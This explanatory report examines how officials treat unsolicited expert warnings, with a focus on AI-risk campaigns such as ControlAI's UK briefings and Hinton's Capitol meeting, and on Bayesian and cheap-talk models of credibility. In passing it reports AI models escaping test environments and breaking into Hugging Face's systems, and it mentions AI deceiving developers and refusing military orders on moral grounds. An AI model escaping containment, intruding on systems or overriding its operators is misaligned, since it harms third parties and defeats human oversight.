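# How governments respond to informal, unmandated safety warnings from outside experts

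## What an informal, unmandated warning is

Experts outside government sometimes tell officials about a danger that nobody in government asked them to assess. They do it in private meetings and letters, or in public statements that they hope officials will read. Experts have long given such warnings about nuclear weapons, pandemics and foreign wars, and in the 2020s researchers and company staff have given them about the risks of artificial intelligence. Officials may listen closely and even agree, but they rarely have a duty to act.

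Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, gave such a warning in 1944. He expected a nuclear arms race after the war and, as CERN Courier recounts, urged the leaders of the Manhattan Project (the American programme to build the bomb), President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill to consider sharing the technology with all nations, including the Soviet Union, as groundwork for international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea. That September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a memorandum recording that the suggestion "is not accepted". In the same memorandum, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing. The two leaders kept it so secret that after Roosevelt's death American officials had no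 authenticated text and had to ask London for a photostat, which Churchill enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Roosevelt broke no rule by hearing Bohr out and then siding with Churchill. The U.S. Supreme Court later ruled, in a 1984 case brought by Minnesota college teachers, that the rights to speak and to petition do not require policymakers to listen or respond to members of the public. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the Court wrote, "the State must be free to consult or not to consult whomever it pleases". It reasoned in part that government makes so many decisions affecting so many people that a general right to be heard would bring it to a halt.

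### Informal and unmandated

An **informal warning** is one that somebody gives in a meeting, call, letter or public statement, outside any official procedure for receiving it. An **unmandated warning** is one that no official or legislature commissioned and that no law requires the warner to give. A warning can be informal without being unmandated, and vice versa.

| | Unmandated | Mandated |
|---|---|---|
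| **Informal** | An expert asks for a private briefing with an official and warns of a danger | A minister commissions advice and hears it off the record |
| **Formal** | An employee chooses to report a danger through an official channel | An expert panel delivers a commissioned report; a company files an incident report that the law requires |

The commissioned report and the incident report are in the same cell for different reasons. The commissioned report is an assessment that an official or legislature has asked for, with a stated question and recipient. The company files its incident report because it has a standing legal duty to do so, whether or not an official asks. The employee's report may be a protected disclosure, which means the law protects the employee from retaliation if the report meets set conditions.

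When a briefing is mandated, its recipients can complain if they don't get what they are owed. In September 2026 Elbridge Colby, an American defence official, gave a classified Senate briefing required by an act of Congress but did not deliver the expected update on defence strategy. "They owe us a report, and we did not get the report," Senator Mike Rounds said afterwards, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. That briefing concerned strategy rather than a hidden danger, but a mandated safety warning would create the same kind of obligation. When a warning is unmandated, the expert has no duty to give it and the official has no duty to act on it.

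Much the same warning can belong in two cells, depending on whether an official asked for it. On 16 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, attended a closed meeting at the US Capitol (Fourlis 2026, in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). Senator Bernie Sanders had convened it, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* a week earlier, so what Hinton said there was informal but not strictly unmandated. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He then went outside and told reporters that AI would get out of control unless somebody slowed it down. No official had asked for that statement, so it was unmandated.

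It also matters that the expert actually warns someone. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) separates warnings from mere signs and indications of trouble. A research paper with an alarming graph may look damning to a later historian, but it is only a sign if nobody used it to tell an official that something bad was coming. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) divides the contents of a warning into claims about what is going to happen, why it matters to the recipient, and what to do. Bohr's warning included all three, though many include only the first.

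### From a hearing to a decision

Four things have to happen before a warning changes policy.

1. An official hears it. This takes more than an unread email; somebody with a part in the decision has to give it attention.
2. The official believes it, at least to the extent of thinking the danger likely enough to matter.
3. A sponsor takes it up. A **sponsor** is an official with authority over the matter who treats the warning as his or her own business.
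4. Government acts on it. The term for this is **uptake**: a change in what government does that an observer can trace to the warning. Meetings and statements of concern do not count.

The losses compound across the four steps. If, for illustration, half of the warnings reaching each step got past it, only one in sixteen would end in action. An expert who has had a friendly meeting has cleared one step, and it is easy to mistake that for more. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London who studies warnings about wars, notes in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) that many outside experts are content to be "heard and understood" and do not press for the remaining steps.

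British AI policy offers examples of the early steps. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, discussed extreme AI risks with Kanishka Narayan, then a new junior minister. According to Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, he came away calling the minister "concerned, open-minded". This is good evidence that Narayan listened to the warning, and perhaps that he believed some of it, but on its own it doesn't show that the government took it up.

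Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, says in The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'* that the Foreign Office talked to many people in 2023 and concluded that loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop) was a plausible and extremely serious outcome. The government then published a regulatory approach that in his view amounted to "Nothing to see here". This is one participant's reading, and the government did set up a taskforce on advanced AI models the same year. If he is right about the sequence, one part of the government believed the warning, but the part writing the policy did not act on it.

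Uptake is hard to establish because an official may act soon after a warning for reasons that predate it. On 23 September 2026, a week after Hinton's briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Hinton may have influenced the text or the timing. But Sanders had called the briefing to discuss AI's "extraordinary dangers", so Hinton is very unlikely to have been the one who persuaded him of them. Unveiling a bill is also still some way from changing what government does.

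The order of the steps can also vary. An official who doubts a warning may act on it anyway, for fear of blame if it turns out to be right. Bill Durodié, a professor of international relations at the University of Bath, points out in *Do Warnings Work?* that a warning shifts some responsibility onto recipients who may never have asked for it. That gives officials a motive to act without being convinced, but also a motive to avoid meeting the expert.

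### What each kind of official can do

"The government" is too coarse a word for the recipient of a warning, because the people inside it hold very different powers.

Legislators can hold briefings and hearings, question ministers in public and introduce bills. They can do much of this alone and quickly, which makes them attractive to outside experts, but they generally cannot direct a department, and they need a majority to pass anything. They can also voice alarm at little risk to themselves. After staff of the AI company Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI could end humanity, one House Democrat voiced concern to Solender (2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*), saying "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency".

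Ministers can direct their departments' work and change the government's own bills. Narayan, by then promoted to Cabinet level, announced that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the latest models. He also said the government would explore strengthening parts of a cyber security bill, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. A minister who believes a warning can therefore sponsor it at once if the danger falls within their department's field, but can only lobby if it falls within a colleague's.

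Political advisers usually have no power to order anything, but they influence whom the minister meets and which papers the minister reads. Civil servants write the advice and draft the options, and they stay when ministers leave, so a warning that convinces them can still have influence after a reshuffle. But they cannot make the political choice. In Russell's story about the Foreign Office, the officials' conclusion did not bind the people choosing. Regulators can often inspect, demand documents and impose penalties without asking a minister first, but only within the field that a statute gives them. If a warning concerns a technology that no statute covers, a regulator may be wholly convinced and still be able to do little except pass it on.

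An expert can therefore choose the right institution but convince the wrong person in it. A warning also has a better chance when it comes from inside government. In 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a committee of MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute cautioned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. Outside researchers had been making that argument for years, but the institute's job is to make such assessments for the government, so Burnham could present its letter as official advice.

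### Why discounting is not always an error

**Discounting** means giving a warning less weight because of who gave it or how it arrived. It is often reasonable from an official's point of view, because officials hear a great many warnings and some are **false alarms**, warnings of a danger that does not exist or is much smaller than claimed. Outside experts tend to see discounting as a failing.

Meyer argues that warnings are fairly rare among experts, who judge them by method and evidence. Decision-makers get them constantly, usually with a request for money, and have learned to look for what the person giving the warning stands to gain. Tony Blair made a similar point in 2002, when he was British prime minister. According to Durodié, Blair said that intelligence about possible threats crossed his desk "all the time" and that only some of it was reliable. Blair thought that acting on every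 general warning would do the terrorists' work for them.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. An office receives 200 warnings a year, of which 10 are true. Its staff judge them fairly well, rating as credible 8 of the 10 true warnings and only a fifth of the 190 false ones, or 38. Of the 46 warnings they find credible, 38 are therefore false alarms, so an official who doubts all 46 will be right about five times in six.

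An official can think a warning is probably false and still have good reason to spend money on it. On the simplest cost-benefit rule, action is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss that action would avert and *C* the cost of acting. With *p* at 8 in 46, or about 17%, action is worthwhile whenever the loss is more than about six times the cost. This reasoning is the core of the argument for taking warnings of catastrophe seriously at low probabilities. But the estimate of *L* often comes from the warner too, and an official who took every claimed loss at face value would end up favouring whoever described the largest disaster.

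False alarms do harm, and officials remember them. Meyer notes that when COVID-19 arrived, many people still recalled the accusation that Britain had overreacted to swine flu in 2009, which turned out much milder than expected. Governments can also legislate on a weak case, so a government's decision to act on a warning doesn't prove that the danger was large. In 1977 Congress required warnings on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings*, describe the dangers of these products as minimal relative to those of products that had needed warnings until then.

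Discounting a warning can be a mistake, most easily when the reason is suspicion of the warner's motive. In September 2026 the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, argued that Democratic senators were suddenly talking about AI risk in order to influence the congressional elections. Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported his remarks and added that leading AI companies had also recently issued warnings, after AI systems broke out of supposedly secure environments. An electoral motive might be a reason to discount the senators, but it doesn't explain the companies' warnings, and the companies' interests need to be examined separately. Some warners try to answer suspicion with a **costly signal**, an act such as giving up equity that an insincere person would be less likely to perform. This is evidence that they mean what they say, though sincere people can be wrong about the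 danger.

### Why lists of ignored warnings mislead

Books and inquiries describe many cases in which officials ignored someone who turned out to be right. For two reasons, these cases cannot support the conclusion that officials are bad at responding to warnings.

One problem in identifying past warnings is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once one knows that it happened. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is the standard example of governments disregarding plentiful warnings. Meyer and two colleagues checked the sources behind that claim. Their chapter *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019) reports that most of these sources contained no actual warning and gave a more ambiguous picture than later writers had claimed. Readers who knew the outcome had mistaken indications for warnings. *When Are Warnings Heeded and What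 Can Warners Do?* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) reports the same problem across the conflicts studied. Researchers had counted too many warnings and overrated how persuasive they were, when analysts had often hedged them heavily or included them in routine reporting.

The other problem is selection. Suppose that historians have collected 20 cases in which officials ignored a correct warning. Those 20 mistakes would be half of all dismissals if officials ignored 40 warnings over the same period, but only 1% if they ignored 2,000. The list alone can't show which is true, because historians rarely write about warnings of disasters that never came. Bohr's visit to Roosevelt is famous partly because the arms race followed, though we cannot know from the history whether openness would have prevented it.

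People also overlook warnings that officials heeded. If government acts and the disaster does not happen, the warning can look like a false alarm. Meyer mentions preventive action against ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001, which drew on recent lessons from Kosovo; far fewer people have heard of it than of Rwanda. To learn how often officials err, one would need to count the true and false warnings they heeded and the true and false warnings they ignored. A list of famous failures includes only true warnings that officials ignored.

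The officials may still be at fault. Without data on false warnings, their error rate is unknown and could be high. Meyer himself advises a healthy scepticism towards leaders who explain why they did not notice or believe a warning. The gravest AI warnings are also harder to assess because the outcome that would show whether they are true has not arrived, and if they are right, nobody should want to wait for it. In the meantime, outsiders can judge whether officials had good reasons at the time for the weight they gave a warning. The useful evidence for this is what officials knew and wrote down before anyone could tell who was right.

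## Who gets a hearing

An outside expert usually asks for a hearing by email, and the official is rarely the first person to read it. In the US Congress the email goes to a scheduler, an aide who keeps the member's diary and recommends which meetings to accept. The scheduler can offer a meeting with the member, pass the request to the chief of staff or an assistant who covers the subject, hand it to a caseworker in the local office, or not reply. In a British MP's office one person may do all of this alongside other work. A minister's diary is run by a private office, a small group of civil servants who often ask the department's specialists whether a meeting is worthwhile, or offer a meeting with the specialists instead. An expert therefore first has to convince staff who can turn the warning away but can't act on it.

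The first limit is how much time lawmakers and their staff have. British MPs typically have three to five staff, according to García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She briefs politicians for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Many of these staff mainly handle constituents' problems, such as housing or benefits cases, and reading about AI takes time from that work. Members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland usually have two to four staff, and some peers have none. She rarely found anyone in these offices who could give much time to AI.

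An unanswered email is weak evidence that an office has considered a warning and rejected it. García Martínez kept writing to people who had ignored her once or twice. She says none of them got angry and some thanked her.

### Donors and constituents

Offices also decide whom to meet partly by who is asking. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a randomised experiment that measured this. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It requested meetings with all 191 members of the House of Representatives from one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill.

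The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and picked one office in each group at random. Its scheduler received an email asking for a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two offices received the same request on behalf of "local constituents". All the people who wanted to attend were both donors and constituents. The email asked for the member of Congress or, failing that, a senior aide. CREDO sent one reminder, and the researchers counted no reply within three weeks as a refusal.

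| Official offered, at this rank or higher | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 30.7% | 37.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether an office gave a meeting, and chance could easily produce the gap between 43% and 48%. (The article's text at one point gives these figures as 57% and 52%, but its table shows that those are the shares of offices that gave no meeting.) The word did make a large difference to who attended. Only 3 of the 127 offices that expected constituents offered a chief of staff or the member, compared with 8 of the 64 that expected donors. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would arise less than 1%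 of the time. For members of Congress alone, the numbers are 3 and 5, so the evidence is weaker (*p* = 0.07).

Kalla and Broockman can't say why the word "donor" worked. Offices may have hoped for money, or they may have assumed that donors knew more about policy or cared more about the bill. Every attendee also lived in the district, so the results don't show how an office treats a researcher who lives elsewhere and offers only knowledge. An unknown researcher may well do worse than either donors or other constituents. But CREDO limited itself to two emails to treat every office alike, and Kalla and Broockman think that phone calls or visits would have secured more meetings.

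The experiment measured access. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and several came from offices that had never answered the emails. The House never voted on the bill. With so few cosponsors, the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether a better meeting leads to a better result, and the researchers leave that question open.

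### Stories and expert information

Experts can change what their emails say, even if they can't change who they are. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested how the content of emails about AI policy affected legislators' engagement. In late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and a control version only described the think tank. The study also varied whether the email presented AI as a matter of technological competition or of ethics. Schiff and Schiff then counted clicks on links to further material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

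Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and stories raised it by 34%, which the researchers treat as equally effective. The ethical framing worked as well as the economic one. These results are somewhat reassuring for experts who fear that legislators respond only to anecdotes. A later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), suggests that stories help legislators understand an issue quickly.

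Both percentages are relative. If 3 in 100 offices had responded to the control email, for example, a 34% increase would mean that about 4 in 100 responded to a story. A click is also a much weaker response than a meeting. It may come from an intern, and it doesn't depend on whether the warning is true, so a false alarm with a good story would presumably get just as many clicks.

One of their results supports the idea that staff time is what limits engagement. Offices engaged more in legislatures that political scientists call more "professional", meaning those with higher pay, longer sessions and more staff. These legislatures differ in many other ways, so staffing may not be the whole reason. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy also engaged more, perhaps because they had more to learn.

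### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

García Martínez gives the most detailed account of what happens once an unmandated AI warning gets a hearing. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, about the same share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the devolved legislatures. She held eight further meetings with staff alone. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began and relied heavily on cold emails offering a 45-minute briefing. She first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, but that was slow, and more of the politicians it emailed cold accepted than she had expected.

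She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, which mostly meant that they had used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. Many valued the chance to ask "silly questions", and several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits. Knowledge of AI in Washington seems similarly limited. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) quotes an American advocate who found at least five congressional offices surprised that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The director of one district office asked the advocate for material explaining what a data centre is.

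Most of the objections she met were about the danger rather than the people warning of it, though some parliamentarians suspected that AI executives talk up the risk to attract investment. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones", and she says that view was fairly common. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others accepted the danger but doubted that government could do anything, since it hadn't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. She also had to explain that an AI system need not be conscious or evil to deceive its developers. Objections like these can take up much of a 45-minute hearing before anyone discusses policy.

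Staff can be both useful to her and an obstacle because they filter information for the politician. They ask more questions than parliamentarians do and say more openly what they don't understand. Parliamentarians are polite and don't tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so she ignores compliments and counts actions, such as an introduction to a colleague, an offer to host an event or public support for the campaign. One in three of the lawmakers she met, roughly two dozen people, publicly supported the campaign.

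The statement they signed is milder than it first looks. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a risk to reduce, a reference to a public statement from 2023. A signatory can agree that these people said so without judging the risk large. ControlAI's statement then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not a ban. Even so, the staff and MPs who first saw a draft told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

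### How the numbers grew

All the figures for this programme come from the campaign or from people close to it. They also mix countries and measure slightly different things.

| Date | Meetings | UK politicians supporting the statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 70+ UK parliamentarians | About 1 in 3 of those briefed | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory UK briefings, 126 of them with the parliamentarian | 100+ | García Martínez |
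| May 2026 | 160+ UK meetings | 125 | lgonza |

The February count covers meetings since September 2024. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* gives a larger total, with more than 200 parliamentarians briefed in little more than a year. ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), puts the total at 279 lawmakers by March 2026, over 100 of them in Canada and Germany. The May figures in the table come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), which compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Its two authors declare a potential conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

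Miotti says about half of the UK lawmakers briefed go on to support the campaign, up from a third the year before. The pitch may have improved, but signing may also have become easier as the list of supporters grew. García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to win, and that existing supporters began introducing their colleagues after 40 to 50 had signed. Lawmakers introduced by a colleague are more likely to be sympathetic before the meeting, so the higher rate doesn't show that the briefing became more persuasive.

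The same problem affects the programme from the beginning, because a parliamentarian who accepts a briefing from a group called ControlAI is probably more worried about AI, or at least more curious, than one who ignores the email. Miotti says the campaign started with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. García Martínez reports that 42% of the 140 introductory briefings were for MPs, which would mean she had reached about 59 of the 650 MPs or their offices by February 2026. Of the 125 supporters in May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. The 7% is a better guide to whether the warning could win a vote than the one-in-two figure.

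### From signatures to law

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do, since a person could "go home very aware" and still not know. ControlAI's supporters have spoken in debates, questioned ministers, proposed amendments and introduced a bill.

According to the impact report, ControlAI sparked two debates in the House of Lords. ControlAI may well have helped, but the debates had other causes too. Lord Fairfax of Cameron put down a question for 8 January 2026, probably for one of the two. His question, as given by the House of Lords Library, asks what the government is doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable "given the recent threat update warning" from the head of MI5, the domestic security service. Fairfax cited a warning from inside government, and it is hard to say whether he would have asked without that warning, or without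 ControlAI.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed amending a cyber security bill to let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI advised on the text. Eleven MPs backed the amendment but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who also appears among ControlAI's supporters, later proposed a similar power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

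On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that such bills very rarely become law without government support. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November.

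Sobel is the bill's parliamentary sponsor but has no authority over AI policy. The people with that authority are harder for ControlAI to reach. In official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author found about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI, compared with at least 530 AI-related meetings for industry. This is partly because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers. By May 2026 it had also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

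Supporters don't all want the same thing from the government. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's effort in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). She also wanted serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. A minister could make that investment and count it as a response to the campaign.

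The timing makes it even harder to credit the briefings. García Martínez herself cites sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development as reasons politicians became more interested. In July 2026, two months before Sobel's bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Some MPs would surely have become alarmed without a briefing, but the briefings probably gave them a bill that was ready to introduce.

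Of the campaigns lgonza compares, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005, most clearly ended in law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined, and 412 MPs signed a motion, a weaker commitment than ControlAI asks for. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was real, so the campaign could use its meetings to discuss the remedy. ControlAI recruited its supporters quickly for a team with about three people on UK parliamentary work, but it first had to persuade them that there was a danger.

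### Hearings in Washington and Ottawa

ControlAI has mostly met staff in Washington, whereas a parliamentarian attended about 90% of its introductory briefings in the UK. In roughly nine months in the US, its team briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, according to lgonza. When only staff attend, what the member hears of the warning depends on what an aide passes on. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with offices in both parties.

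Experts who are invited to testify don't have to get past an official's scheduler. ControlAI says its briefings led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, where Miotti and several AI researchers testified. If that is right, an unmandated warning became a mandated one, though the committee still did not have to act on it.

Experts who are invited to speak also have to share the time with other guests and other topics. On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Representative Dave Min, who attended, reports that the members' concerns varied widely. One asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another about AI-generated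 pornography. A third feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how districts could attract AI firms.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI policy group, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns. The testimony did not settle how large the danger was. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that members' conclusions would matter, saying he had no faith in Congress to put common-sense guardrails in place.

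Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was also there. Five months later she was among the lawmakers who introduced the House bill to ban superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Her attendance may not have led to the bill, since the concerns she raised in April were about the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and the climate, and the summer's security incidents happened between April and September. The bill was still in committee in November.

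## How officials judge a warner they did not ask

An official who has heard a warning still has to decide how much to make of it. Dividing both sides of the cost-benefit rule *p* × *L* > *C* by the loss gives a threshold. Action is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / *L*

where *p* is now the official's estimate after hearing the warning, and *C* and *L* are still the cost of acting and the loss averted. If a measure costs £10 million and would save £100 million, the threshold is 10%. Only the loss that the measure would really prevent counts. If it had an even chance of failing, the expected saving would be £50 million and the threshold would be 20%.

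### Working through one warning

To estimate *p*, a careful official needs to know how likely the danger seemed before anyone spoke, how often experts would give such a warning if the danger were real, and how often they would give it if there were no danger. Suppose, for illustration, that these figures are 2%, 90% and 20%, and that the threshold is 10%.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible dangers, 20 are real. Experts warn about 18 of these and 196 of the other 980. Since 18 of the 214 warnings are true, an official who hears one should raise the estimated probability of danger from 2% to 8.4%. The official raises the estimate but still does nothing, so an outsider might well conclude that the official had not listened.

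Experts are 4.5 times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not (90% against 20%), so the warning multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5, from 1:49 to 4.5:49. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of the warning. An expert who warns about everything never misses a real danger, but has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the warnings don't change anyone's estimate.

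The result depends on the official's starting point. An official who began at 3% would reach 12% after the same warning and would act. Two careful people can therefore disagree about what to do even if both judge the expert correctly. Starting points probably mattered in a real case Meyer describes. European officials had planned for a flu epidemic and may have underestimated the new coronavirus in 2020 partly for that reason, whereas many Asian leaders had more dangerous viruses in mind. Meyer advises experts to find out which past case an official is reasoning from and, if necessary, to challenge it.

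An expert can also propose a cheaper measure. At a probability of 8.4%, the official should refuse one that costs a tenth of the loss it averts but accept one that costs a twentieth. Meyer recommends giving officials a range of options they can act on the same day. He thinks the epidemic model from Imperial College London was influential partly because it showed how death rates might change under each policy. But he also describes a dilemma, since experts can lose credibility by proposing something that officials consider politically impossible. British officials at first thought a lockdown like those in China and Italy was inconceivable, so they did not examine it in depth.

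If the expert described a disaster ten times larger and the official believed it, the threshold would fall to 1%, and the original warning would easily be enough. But a more extreme claim may also seem less plausible, and one lawmaker has said that extreme predictions about AI undermine credibility.

### Costly signals and second opinions

A costly signal can make a warning more credible by deterring some false alarms. Dean (2017) explains in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes on game theory, that such signals are honest because their cost differs between types of people. A person who believes that a company's technology may kill everyone loses little, in their own view, by giving up shares in it, while someone who only wants attention loses a lot. If such a cost cuts the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% and everyone with a real danger to report still speaks up, there are 18 true warnings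 for every 49 false ones, and the official's estimate that a warning is true rises to 27%.

The 27% figure assumes that every sincere expert still speaks up, but many people with real concerns have mortgages and may keep quiet if speaking would mean losing their jobs. If that risk silenced half of the sincere experts, a warning would raise the probability of danger to only 16%. If it deterred sincere and insincere people in equal proportion, a warning would be exactly as strong as evidence as it was without the risk. The risk also makes silence harder to interpret. In the original example, silence lowers the probability of danger from 2% to about 0.3%, but when half of the sincere experts have been scared off, the probability falls only to 1.2%.

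A costly signal also cannot rule out honest mistakes. Suppose that of the 20 percentage points of false alarms, 15 come from people with something to gain and 5 from people who are honestly mistaken. Requiring a sacrifice can screen out the first group but not the second, because people in the second group believe their warnings and will make the sacrifice. Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he left the AI company Anthropic, but that does not rule out an honest mistake in his warning.

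A second warning can help as much as a costly signal. If two experts judge the danger independently, each with the original rates, both will warn 81% of the time when the danger is real and 4% of the time when it is not. After hearing both warnings, the official would put the probability of real danger at 29%. The second warning adds nothing if the second expert always repeats the first. If the second expert copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half, the probability after two warnings is 13%.

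| What the official hears | Rate if danger is real | Rate if it is not | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 90% | 20% | 8.4% |
| One costly warning, no sincere expert deterred | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| One costly warning, half of sincere experts deterred | 45% | 5% | 16% |
| Two independent warnings | 81% | 4% | 29% |
| Two warnings, the second copied half the time | 85.5% | 12% | 13% |
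| Two warnings, the second always copied | 90% | 20% | 8.4% |

This can happen without colleagues deliberately copying each other. They may have trained in the same department, read the same papers and relied on the same data, so if one is wrong, the rest probably are too. Suppose that in 5% of cases where there is no danger, the whole field wrongly believes there is. No number of signatures could then raise the official's estimate above 29%, even if every expert speaks up whenever the danger is real. Meyer suggests that experts who lack credibility with an official can team up through open letters and joint statements. On this arithmetic, the thirtieth signature from the same field adds very little evidence, but one from somebody with different data, or with a stake in there being no danger, could add a lot.

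An official will seldom know any of these rates, but the calculation still shows what to ask. How the expert reached the conclusion, and who else reached it independently, will usually matter more than how alarmed the expert is.

### What a biased warner can convey

The calculation so far treats the two rates as fixed, but experts choose what to say, and they know that officials are guessing at their motives. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model of this problem. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the recipient cannot check them.

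In the simplest version of the model, an expert learns the size of a risk, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The official doesn't know the risk, but hears the expert's message and chooses how strongly to respond. The official wants a response equal to the risk, while the expert wants one equal to the risk plus a bias, *b*. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they wanted.

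An expert can have this bias without being greedy or dishonest. One who cares more about safety than the official does, or who won't have to pay for the precautions, will want a stronger response to the same facts. This difference matters because both the expert and the official know about it.

With a bias of 0.1, the expert can't credibly report a precise figure. If the official took every figure literally, an expert who saw a risk of 0.4 would report 0.5 to get a response of 0.5. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the expert would add another 0.1, and so on. Both are better off with a cruder report, in which the expert either raises the alarm or doesn't.

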